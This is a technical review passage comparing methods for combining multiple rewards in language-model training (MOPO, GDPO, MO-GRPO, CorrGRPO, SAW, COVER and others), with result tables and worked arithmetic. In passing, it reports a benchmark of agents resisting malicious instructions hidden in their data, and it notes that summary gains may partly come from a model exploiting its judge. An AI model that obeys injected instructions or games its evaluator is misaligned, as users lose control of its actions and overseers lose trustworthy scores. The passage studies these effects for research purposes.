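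For any fixed λ, however, this is still a weighted sum, though of win rates instead of scores. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that other methods miss parts of the Pareto front because they reduce several objectives to one combined reward. Their own method finds the weights automatically, but it still has the limits of a weighted sum.

MOPO trains the language model to imitate the responses in the dataset, weighting each one by the formula above. It uses a pessimistic estimate of the secondary win rates, so that errors in the data are less likely to hide a violation. Because developers rarely know which floors are achievable, it regularly resets each floor to a fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved. This makes the floor a weaker guarantee than the basic idea suggests.

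In a test with three objectives, Agnihotri and colleagues trained a 7B model and scored its responses to 2,000 prompts. The rewards are normalised, and higher is better.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| PARM | 0.31 | **0.23** | 0.17 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
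| DPO on agreed pairs only | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| MOPO | **0.39** | 0.17 | **0.22** |

Among the methods meant to balance the objectives, MOPO did best on two of the three objectives, and PARM did best on harmlessness. Dropping the conflicting pairs and training only on the agreed pairs beat MODPO on all three. This is surprising given MODPO's good results in the studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, and suggests that rankings of these methods depend heavily on the data and tuning. In most of the tests with two objectives on the same 7B model, MODPO and the agreed pairs were close. For example, MODPO scored 0.35 on helpfulness and 0.33 on harmlessness, compared with 0.34 and 0.38 for the agreed pairs and 0.53 and 0.51 for MOPO.

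### Costs and baselines

The second column below assumes that a developer has two metrics and wants five different compromises between them.

| Method | Training needed | Compared with | Tested against pairs built from combined scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | 5 runs | Mostly serves as a baseline | No |
| MODPO | 5 runs, plus a reward model if the second metric has no scores | Reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, merging, loss weighting, picking the best of many samples | Not in the main tests |
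| Merging (DPO soups) | 2 runs | Mostly serves as a baseline | No |
| Majority voting | 1 run, with a single compromise | Sums of raw and normalised scores | Yes, for images |
| SIPO | 4 runs, plus generating, rewriting and filtering responses | MODPO, merging, loss weighting, MOD | No |
| RACO | 5 runs, with a gradient per metric at each step | Loss weighting, AMoPO | No |
| MOPO | 5 runs, one per floor | Rewards-in-Context, PARM, MODPO, DPO on agreed pairs | Only in a toy problem |

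In MOPO's toy problem, where inputs and outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, DPO on pairs labelled by a weighted sum missed large parts of the Pareto front. That isn't a serious failure, since one set of weights is supposed to select one compromise. In the language-model tests, Agnihotri and colleagues treat MODPO as the equivalent of this baseline. But MODPO picks the winner of each pair by one metric and uses the other only as a margin, so on the ice pair it pushes the model towards A, while DPO on the average pushes it towards B.

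The baseline is missing partly because these methods usually start with human judgements about which response is more helpful or more harmless, which provide no scores to average. Chen and colleagues' summary data, for instance, records only which summary people preferred. But Zhou and colleagues and Agnihotri and colleagues had reward models that could score every response, so they could have labelled pairs by the weighted total and run ordinary DPO on them. In a study like the tutoring one, every candidate already has a score on every metric, so the averaged baseline takes a single DPO run.

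## How does online reinforcement learning combine several rewards?

Developers who train with GRPO usually add the rewards into a single reward. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead standardise each reward separately, give an easy reward only when the response has also earned a harder one, or change the weights during training. Each did better than summing in most of its developers' own tests. But standardising each reward magnifies small differences and scoring errors. CorrGRPO, which is designed for rewards with a large spread, does not make such a reward less dominant within a group of responses.

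### Advantage collapse

Suppose a model writes two responses to a prompt and two yes/no rewards score them, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. Liu and colleagues worked out the advantages for every combination of totals.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ±0.7071 | ±0.5 | ±0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | ±0.7071 | ±1 | ±1.4142 |
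| 1 and 2 | ±0.7071 | ±0.5 | ±0.7071 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(They use the sample standard deviation. With the population version, as in the ice example, 0.7071 becomes 1 and 1.4142 becomes 2.)

When a prompt has two responses, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it beats the other on one reward or on both. Liu and colleagues call this a collapse and argue that beating the other on both should produce a stronger training signal. The collapse removes information about how much one prompt should count compared with another in the same update, but it doesn't change which response ranks higher. This also happens with a single reward, since GRPO treats a pair scored 0.1 and 0.2 like a pair scored 0.1 and 0.9.

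Their alternative, GDPO, has three steps:

1. Standardise each reward separately within the group.
2. Add up the results for each response, with weights if some rewards matter more.
3. Standardise these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more than GRPO. A higher count alone doesn't make the signal better, since adding random numbers would also raise it. GDPO also doesn't prevent every collapse. In one of their examples, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. All three end up with an advantage of zero under GDPO, as they do under GRPO, because the second reward is the exact reverse of the first and the two cancel. Liu and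 colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but that is true only for each reward separately.

### Tool calls and short proofs of skill

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must pick the right software function and fill in its inputs. One reward was 0 or 1, depending on whether the output had the correct format. The other ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how closely the call matched the correct one. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are averages of five training runs.

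| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The 3B model gained less from the switch to GDPO. Its accuracy rose from 39.20% to 40.87%, and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 81.64% to 82.23%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training became unstable without division by the standard deviation. But an average of 0% means that all five runs failed in the same way, so the cause may be more systematic. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. If half the responses in a group score 3 on correctness and the rest score −3, their advantages without the division are ±3. If all the responses tie on correctness and half have the right format, the advantages are only ±0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation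 makes both ±1, so when correctness is tied, differences in format affect training as much as differences in correctness do in other groups.

The second test used competition maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On the AIME 2024 exam, a 1.5B model changed as follows:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
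| GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |

GDPO made the answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO lost nearly seven points. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gap between the two methods is about two problems. GDPO was also more accurate on the other four maths benchmarks, by 0.5 to 4.5 points. The evidence from two larger models is weaker. Across their ten results, GDPO was more accurate in five, less accurate in four and tied in one, though it always had fewer responses over the limit.

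### Why lower weights often fail

With both methods, the 1.5B model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness reward dropped. Writing less is much easier than solving harder problems. Giving length a smaller weight could help, but GRPO cancels the weight on problems that the model can't solve.

Suppose all the answers to a problem are wrong and half of them are short. With a weight of 1 on length, the short answers get a reward of 1 and the long ones 0. With a weight of 0.25, they get 0.25 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.125 in the second, so the advantages are ±1 in both. GDPO applies the weight after standardising, so a weight of 0.25 gives the short answers +0.25 before the final batch step. Even with GDPO, no reward on such problems counteracts the pressure to shorten answers.

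A conditioned reward avoids this because the response gets the easy reward only if it reaches a chosen score on the hard one. Here, a short answer gets the length reward only if it's also correct. Each reward in the next table is worth 1 point.

| Answer | Total, ordinary length reward | GRPO advantage | Total, conditioned length reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | +1.41 | 2 | +1.51 |
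| Correct but long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |

GRPO on the ordinary sum doesn't distinguish the two middle answers, as with accuracy and format in the geometry problems. GDPO doesn't either, because the two standardised rewards cancel for both answers. Conditioning the length reward on correctness separates them under both methods. It also removes the problem with unsolved questions, because when every answer is wrong, no answer earns the length reward and the group gives no signal.

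Liu and colleagues tried both kinds of length reward on a 7B model with four different weights. Each cell gives AIME accuracy, then the share of responses over the length limit. Before training, these were 55.4% and 85.6%.

| Weight on length | GRPO, ordinary | GDPO, ordinary | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
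| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

With the ordinary reward, halving the weight hardly changed how many responses were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Accuracy under GRPO rose steadily as the weight fell. Conditioning had a larger effect. At full weight, it raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above that of the untrained model, but it also raised the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. With conditioning, lowering the weight also consistently increased that share.

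With a conditioned reward and a weight of 0.25, GRPO nearly catches up with GDPO on accuracy. GRPO averages 70.6% over all five maths benchmarks, compared with 71.2% for GDPO at the same weight and 70.4% for GDPO at full weight. The remaining difference is mostly in response length. GRPO exceeded the length limit on 20.2% of responses, compared with 13.8% for GDPO at the same weight and 4.9% at full weight.

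Conditioning an easy reward on a hard one makes the easy reward at least as rare as the hard one. It also suits only qualities that don't matter in a failed response, such as brevity. If a developer gave a safety reward only for correct answers, the model would get no reward for making its wrong answers safe.

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7B model to write programs, with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short solutions, given only when the program passed every test. The model passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more of the tests with GDPO than with GRPO on four benchmarks. They then added a third reward for programs that run without errors. GDPO still produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses than GRPO, but the share of tests passed was about the same. With GDPO, adding the third reward lowered the share of tests passed on all four benchmarks, in one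 case from 48.4% to 45.1%. Standardising gives every reward equal weight, so each added reward reduces the influence of the one the developer cares about most.

### MO-GRPO and rewards with a large spread

*MO-GRPO* had already proposed standardising each reward separately in 2025, without the batch step. It arrived at the idea by calculating how closely each reward correlates with the GRPO advantage. For uncorrelated rewards and a very large group, the answer is simple:

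correlation of reward k with the advantage = standard deviation of reward k / standard deviation of the total

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The rewards' correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second reward. The squares of these correlations are the effective weights, 4% and 96%. Standardising each reward separately before adding them gives each of K uncorrelated rewards the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two rewards.

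The method also gives the same result if a reward is multiplied by 100 or has a constant added to it, which is convenient for learned reward models with arbitrary scales. A developer who wants some rewards to count more than others has to apply the weights after standardising.

In the Japanese translation experiments, where GRPO had raised readability but lowered quality, MO-GRPO prevented the drop in quality. With MO-GRPO, the 3B Sarashina model's readability score rose from 0.70 to 0.76 and its quality score rose from 0.66 to 0.69, close to the 0.70 it reached when quality was the only reward. A judge model preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations over those of the untrained model 76.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% for GRPO. For Llama, the rates were 68.8% with MO-GRPO and 35.6% with GRPO.

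The result for Qwen is harder to interpret. Its win rate with MO-GRPO was 88.8%, the highest of all, although the quality reward stayed at 0.67 and the readability reward rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. The two rewards barely captured whatever made the judge prefer those translations.

In translation into Chinese, much of the problem came from a faulty reward. The readability formula gave good scores to text that wasn't Chinese. After GRPO, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for writing in the wrong language reduced the share to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. The penalty also nearly closed the gap in win rates. Without it, GRPO's win rate was 33.2% and MO-GRPO's was 71.7%. With it, the rates were 71.5% and 74.0%.

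A fixed scale worked nearly as well as standardising within each group. The researchers measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those values throughout training. This also prevented the loss of quality, so most of the benefit seems to come from putting the rewards on comparable scales. But fixed values have to be measured separately beforehand, and they can become wrong when the type of text changes.

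Giving conflicting rewards equal influence can also leave a model's scores almost unchanged. In a test on general instructions, one reward favoured long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers regard staying near the original model as the best outcome when both rewards matter, but a developer could get nearly the same scores without training.

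*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) proposed the same standardisation for a model that identifies aircraft, flowers and cars in photographs. With rewards for accuracy and format, the standardisation raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points over GRPO in all six comparisons.

### What CorrGRPO changes

Hu and colleagues started from the number that GRPO divides by. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. For three rewards,

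Var(R₁ + R₂ + R₃) = Var(R₁) + Var(R₂) + Var(R₃) + 2 × [Cov(R₁, R₂) + Cov(R₁, R₃) + Cov(R₂, R₃)]

In the example where the third reward alone accounts for 91% of the variance, this sum is 15.55. The first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, but their scale is so small that the correlation hardly affects the result.

CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, and each variance with 1. The sum becomes 3 + 2 × (0.98 + 0.11 + 0.11), or about 5.4. Both methods have the same numerator, but GRPO divides it by the square root of 15.55, or 3.94, while CorrGRPO divides it by the square root of 5.4, or 2.32.

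Every advantage in this group therefore becomes 1.7 times as large, but the third reward still determines which responses the model should imitate. Hu and colleagues explain in an appendix that their method changes the size of each group's update but not its direction. So CorrGRPO can give one prompt more weight than another, but unlike GDPO and MO-GRPO, it can't keep a large reward from outweighing a small one within a group.

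With a single reward, the sum of correlations is 1, and CorrGRPO becomes GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Some of CorrGRPO's effect may therefore come from dropping that division rather than from the correlations. The main experiments compare CorrGRPO with GRPO and GDPO, but not with GRPO without the division.

The formula can produce very large advantages when rewards oppose each other. Suppose two of four responses earn a reward worth 1 and the other two earn a different reward worth 0.5. The correlation is −1, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and only a tiny constant prevents division by zero. With the constant in the published code, the advantages would be ±250, compared with ±1 under GRPO. Limits on the size of an update would contain the damage, but this prompt would outweigh the rest of its batch.

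CorrGRPO still did well in its developers' tests. They trained four sizes of a coding model on seven weighted rewards, including the chain from valid syntax to passing all tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
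| 3B | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GRPO and GDPO scored about the same at every model size except 7B. The seven rewards were on such different scales that GDPO should have had a lot to correct, so these results are evidence that standardising each reward separately does not reliably help.

The largest gain was on the 228 test problems that resembled the training data. The 7B model solved 55 of them after training with CorrGRPO, 37 with GDPO and 36 with GRPO. When Hu and colleagues added their correction to GDPO, the 7B model's average over the four benchmarks fell from 48.88% to 48.21%.

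Hu and colleagues' efficiency scores are based on very few programs. Efficiency is the share of solved problems on which the model's program ran faster than a reference program, averaged over eight rounds of timing. The 0.5B model trained with CorrGRPO has the highest score, 67.86%, but it solved only 9 of the 228 problems. Probably only seven of its programs qualified for timing, since 67.86% is 38 of 56 comparisons (seven programs over eight rounds), and GRPO's 60.71% would be 34 of 56. Hu and colleagues nevertheless use the CorrGRPO model as one end of the Pareto front between correctness and speed.

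The differences were bigger in a test on agents that must complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in their data. On one benchmark, attacks on a 7B model succeeded 36.17% of the time before training, 13.53% after GRPO and 6.17% after CorrGRPO. The two rewards, one for completing the task and one for resisting the attack, are both yes/no and have equal weights, so neither can be on a much larger scale than the other. The imbalance that motivated CorrGRPO is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

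### Rare successes and noise

Standardising gives a rare success a very large score, which is useful if the success is real, because the model gets few chances to learn from it. But if the scorer mistakenly marks a failure as a rare success, the failure gets the same very large score.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and eight are correct. A second reward checks whether each answer cites a valid source. None does, but the checker wrongly passes one of the incorrect answers.

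| Answers | Number | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no valid source | 8 | +0.88 | +0.74 |
| Wrong, source passed by mistake | 1 | +0.88 | +2.87 |
| Wrong, no valid source | 7 | −1.13 | −1.26 |

GRPO already reinforces the mistaken answer as strongly as a correct one, and GDPO reinforces it almost four times as strongly as a correct one. The effect grows with group size, because a single success among n responses gets a standardised score of √(n − 1), which is 3.87 for the 16 responses here.

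Continuous rewards have a similar problem when the scores are close together, as the tutor-response scores were in the fractions example from the tutoring study. If each metric were standardised across the four turns, the full solution would get −1.70 for its tutor response and −1 for failing to match the pupil's correctness. A difference of a few hundredths in a language model's predictions would therefore outweigh a mismatch with the pupil.

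In other cases, standardising reduces noise. *MO-GRPO* includes a simple simulation in which a program chooses among 50 actions. Three rewards measure the same underlying value, with random errors of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO mostly followed the reward with the largest errors and learned slowly from the other two. Standardising each reward separately gave all three equal weight, and the program found good actions sooner. The method therefore helps when the noisy reward has a large spread and hurts when it has a small one.

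### Weighting by relative spread

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a reward's spread is small because the model has already mastered it. Its method, stage-aware dynamic weighting, recalculates the weights at every training step from each reward's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Each reward's weight is its coefficient divided by the sum of all the coefficients. SAW can apply the weights to the rewards before GRPO or to the standardised rewards in GDPO.

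The next table follows an example from He and colleagues. The model has nearly mastered the first reward, so they regard small differences in that reward as noise. The model has only begun to learn the second reward, and response 1 is the first to earn any of it.

| Response | Mastered reward | New reward | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step | GRPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | +0.32 | +1.73 |
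| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | +1.63 | +0.84 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

GRPO and GDPO both rank response 2 first. The coefficients of variation are 0.02 for the mastered reward and 1.73 for the new one, so SAW gives the new reward 99% of the weight and ranks response 1 first. If response 1 had scored 0.4 instead of 0.04 on the new reward, GRPO would also have ranked it first. GDPO's advantages would not have changed, because standardising removes the size of the gap.

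SAW is based on the assumption that variation in a reward is informative when the model rarely earns it and meaningless once the model has mastered it. For a yes/no reward with success rate p, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p), which is 4.4 at a success rate of 5%, 1 at 50% and 0.2 at 95%. This coefficient equals the standardised score of a success, so combining SAW with GDPO magnifies both rare successes and rare scoring errors twice. He and colleagues also point out that adding a constant to the reward changes the coefficient, and their method must add one for rewards that can be negative.

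SAW did better than equal weights in all of the experiments, mostly by a small margin. Tool-calling results are percentages averaged over four evaluations, and summaries are scored out of 20.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 32.55 | 33.53 | 33.82 | 34.02 |
| Tool calling, 3B | 36.27 | 36.35 | 35.58 | 36.62 |
| Summaries, 1.5B | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

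The 3B row is also a check on GDPO by a different team, which used the same training data and a newer version of the same benchmark and found that GDPO did slightly worse than GRPO. In the summary task, the same judge model scored both the training responses and the final test, so part of the gain on that task could come from exploiting the judge.

SAW's main attraction is that it adds little training time. It made each training step at most 2.7% slower in the tool-calling runs. An alternative that compares the rewards' gradients made steps 159% to 189% slower and usually scored a little lower.

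### Weighting by room for improvement

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the average reward instead of its spread. They define a reward's saturation as its batch average on a scale from the lowest possible score (0) to the highest (1). Their method then multiplies each standardised reward by

weight = nominal weight × (1 − saturation)^γ

At γ = 0, this is GDPO. Larger values of γ shift more influence to the rewards with the most room for improvement.

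Suppose format has a saturation of 0.95 and correctness 0.40, with equal nominal weights and γ = 0.75. The weights become 0.11 and 0.68, so correctness counts about six times as much as format. A well-formatted wrong answer with standardised scores of +1.5 for format and −0.5 for correctness has a total of +1 in GDPO, so the model learns to write more like it. With the new weights, the total is −0.18, so the model learns to write less like it. In this example, the total is negative when γ is above 0.44.

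Unlike SAW, this rule doesn't give a rare reward an ever larger weight, because 1 − saturation can't exceed 1. But it relies on the model being able to reach the maximum score. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the length reward fell with every additional token, so no real answer could reach the maximum. Such a reward always seems to have room for improvement, so it keeps some of its weight.

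In Wang and colleagues' first set of maths tests, models trained with saturation-aware weighting were more accurate than those trained with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per model. They exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the comparisons, though never on more than 1.7% of responses. A later test started from a 7B reasoning model and used two or three training runs per method. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks, with the standard deviation between runs where Wang and colleagues report it.

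| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

The GRPO run isn't a fair comparison because it also had a format reward and a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The models trained with SAW and the saturation-aware method wrote equally long answers, and the 2.5-point gap between them is small for so few runs. Wang and colleagues tried four values of γ and picked this one as a compromise, whereas SAW has no such setting to tune.

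Models trained with either method wrote much longer answers than those trained with GDPO. This may explain a large part of their lead, because a weaker pressure for brevity lets a model reason at greater length. A fixed lower weight on length might have had the same effect, but the comparison doesn't include GDPO with such a weight. The average also hides a large drop in accuracy on AIME, the hardest benchmark, from 50.0% before training to 28.3% after training with the saturation-aware method.

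Wang and colleagues tested the effect of noise by setting a random share of the length rewards to zero. With 10% of them corrupted, no method lost more than 0.4 percentage points of correctness. At 30%, GDPO lost 5.9 points, SAW 2.3 and the saturation-aware method 2.1 to 2.7. DVAO, which sets its weights by variance, lost 10.2 points, roughly all it had gained from training.

GDPO's large loss is consistent with how standardising works. Once a model keeps nearly all its answers short, the length reward is the same for every response and has no effect. If errors affect 30% of the scores at random, about 75% of groups of four contain both corrupted and uncorrupted scores, and GDPO scales that random difference up to full size. But at 10%, the same would happen in 34% of groups, and those runs lost almost nothing. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact ranking of the methods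 is uncertain.

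## Do advanced combination methods beat a simple average?

Advanced methods sometimes beat a simple average, but none does so reliably. Many of the reported gains come from comparisons with a weak version of the average, in which the scores were not standardised or the weights were not tuned. The developers of the main DPO-based methods mostly left the average out of their language-model tests.

### A high mean, or no metric made worse

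A simple average can be adequate in two senses. The trained model may have a high mean score across the metrics, or training may have improved some metrics without making any others worse. A method can produce a high mean score and still make some metrics worse.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for which metrics a small training step will improve. The step multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of η times its combined score R, where η is the step size, and then rescales. The expected score on metric k changes by approximately

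η × Cov(rₖ, R)

averaged over prompts. A metric therefore improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on it. With a weighted sum, this covariance has the same sign as the metric's effective weight.

Suppose a model gives each of the four answers about floating ice equally often, and R is the average of accuracy, clarity and brevity. The covariances with R are 0 for accuracy, 0.025 for clarity and 0.005 for brevity. A small training step on R raises the mean score, mostly through clarity, but doesn't make the answers more accurate. If accuracy had a negative covariance with R, the mean score would still rise, but accuracy would fall.

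Whether a model got worse also depends on what it is compared with. When Lu and Jiang trained a 1.5B model on maths problems with an equally weighted sum of rewards, accuracy rose from 2% to a peak of about 50% and then fell to 36%. The model was still much more accurate than before training, but less accurate than earlier in the same run.

### The case for the average

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, compared seven ways of combining scores on a dozen principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged pairs of responses on each principle, and Williams trained a separate preference model on each set of judgements. Williams then combined the models' scores into one reward for PPO, using a weighted sum, the minimum, a softer version of the minimum, the median, a low quantile, the geometric mean, or the mean minus a penalty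 for disagreement.

The first six rules predicted human choices about equally well, and better than a single preference model did. This test didn't include the rule with the penalty. Williams then trained GPT-2-medium with the different rules and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the models' responses. The differences were "indistinguishable from noise".

The ice answers suggest why such different rules might lead to similar models.

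| Answer | Mean | Minimum | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hydrogen bonds | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| B: water spreads out | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| C: boat comparison | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| D: trapped air | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.42 |

Every rule ranks B and C above A and D, so the rules give the same label to four of the six possible pairs. They disagree only about the order of B and C and the order of A and D. Agreement should be even more common when the metrics are positively correlated, as some of Williams's principles were.

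The experiment is weak evidence that the choice of rule never matters. GPT-2-medium has about a twentieth of the parameters of a 7B model, and its responses may differ so much in basic coherence that the same one scores better on most principles. GPT-4-Turbo also gave only an overall preference, so the comparison might have shown no difference even if one rule had produced more factual but less empathetic answers. Williams used human raters for the 7B models, but they compared the method with a single preference model, not the rules with each other.

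The other classic defence of the simple average comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. Researchers had proposed many optimisers that adjust the tasks' gradients, usually reporting that they beat adding up the losses. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues retested several of these optimisers against the plain sum in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022). They let every method use ordinary safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping, and chose models on validation data before testing them.

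No specialised optimiser consistently beat the sum. On a two-task image dataset, for example, the confidence intervals from ten runs overlapped. The sum also took less compute, because it needs one gradient calculation per step instead of one per task. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised optimisers had worked partly by reducing overfitting, which simpler techniques can also do. They cite a concurrent review by Xin and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion by tuning the weights in the sum.

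These experiments covered supervised learning and reinforcement learning, but not language models. Their tasks also differed from reward metrics. A network can label an image correctly for one task without affecting its label for another, but reward metrics all score the same response, so shortening it can raise one score and lower another.

### The case for advanced methods

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that in a weighted sum, many small gains can hide a critically low score, and that the sum rewards further improvement on a metric that is already satisfactory. Applying a curved function to each score before summing can correct this. With a logarithm, for instance, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. Averaging the logarithms ranks responses in the same order as the geometric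 mean, one of the rules that made no clear difference in Williams's test.

The GDPO and CorrGRPO papers reported gains over summed rewards in most of their tests, and the MODPO, SIPO and MOPO papers reported better trade-offs than related methods. These gains could come from solving three problems, one of which an ordinary average can also handle.

Unequal scales are the easiest problem to fix. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on a learned preference score and a checklist of yes/no questions about whether the image matched the prompt. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, but GDPO raised both, and it raised the checklist score more than training on the checklist alone did. But a developer could also standardise the scores once and then average them. In the *MO-GRPO* translation experiments, this worked nearly as well as standardising within each group.

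Unequal difficulty is harder to fix, because the model can master an easy reward while it is still learning a hard one. This is a good argument for changing the weights during training or giving the easy reward only to responses that earn the hard one.

If the metrics truly conflict, no combination method can avoid a trade-off. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that adjusting the weights during training consistently beat fixed weights, but that the gains were limited for two 8B models whose accuracy fell whenever their responses became shorter. For such models, the combination method mainly determines how much accuracy they lose in exchange for shorter responses.

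### Nine methods on language models

Lu and Jiang ran the broadest recent comparison. They tested an equally weighted sum, eight alternatives, including MGDA and other gradient methods from multi-task learning, and their own method, COVER. For maths, they rewarded correct answers, a clear step-by-step layout and responses shorter than the running average in that training run. Most experiments used REINFORCE++, a form of online reinforcement learning without GRPO's limits on the size of an update.

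Their results for the 1.5B base model, averaged over three runs, show how much the combined rewards reduced accuracy. "Dynamic" is the gradient-based version of the 2025 method that Lu and Jiang developed with colleagues for adjusting weights.

| Training | Final accuracy | Clarity | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy alone | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |
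| Dynamic | 0.361 | 0.994 | 112 |
| COVER | 0.353 | 0.996 | 120 |

All three combined rewards led to much lower accuracy than the accuracy reward alone, and the two adaptive methods did no better than the sum. The pressure to write short responses probably caused part of the drop.

The model mattered more than the method. On an instruction-tuned version of the 1.5B model, accuracy ended below its starting level under every method except PAMA, which hardly changed the model. On Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model, eight of the ten methods improved all three qualities together. Accuracy fell substantially from its peak only under the equally weighted sum, and the model again failed to learn under PAMA.

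*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025), which introduced PAMA, reports success on models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters. PAMA may have failed here because the rewards were different or because of how Lu and Jiang adapted it, so this comparison alone can't show that PAMA doesn't work.

COVER uses the covariance rule to adjust the weights:

1. For each prompt, calculate the covariance between each reward and the advantages that drive the update.
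2. Average the covariances over the batch and smooth them over time.
3. If a reward's covariance is below a chosen target, raise its weight. Otherwise leave the weight alone.

With a higher covariance target than in the table, COVER reached an accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the sum. But the covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until that weight was 74% of the total. A fixed sum with more weight on accuracy might have done as well, but Lu and Jiang don't report one for this task. Responses also became longer, at 189 tokens instead of 116.

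Stopping training early, an ordinary safeguard of the kind Kurin and colleagues recommend, might have helped even more. Under the equally weighted sum, accuracy peaked at 0.507, well above COVER's final 0.435. That peak comes from test scores, so a developer who used validation data to choose when to stop would probably get slightly lower accuracy. Clarity or brevity might also have been worse at that point.

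COVER's advantage depended on the training algorithm too. On Qwen3-1.7B with REINFORCE++, accuracy fell 20 percentage points from its peak with the sum and four with COVER. With GRPO, both methods ended at about 62% accuracy, and COVER also matched the sum on the two older models.

The advanced method also could not save a metric that collapsed quickly. In a news-summary task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and the share of the reference summary they covered fell from 0.24 to 0.05 under both methods.

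### Fixed weights other than equal ones

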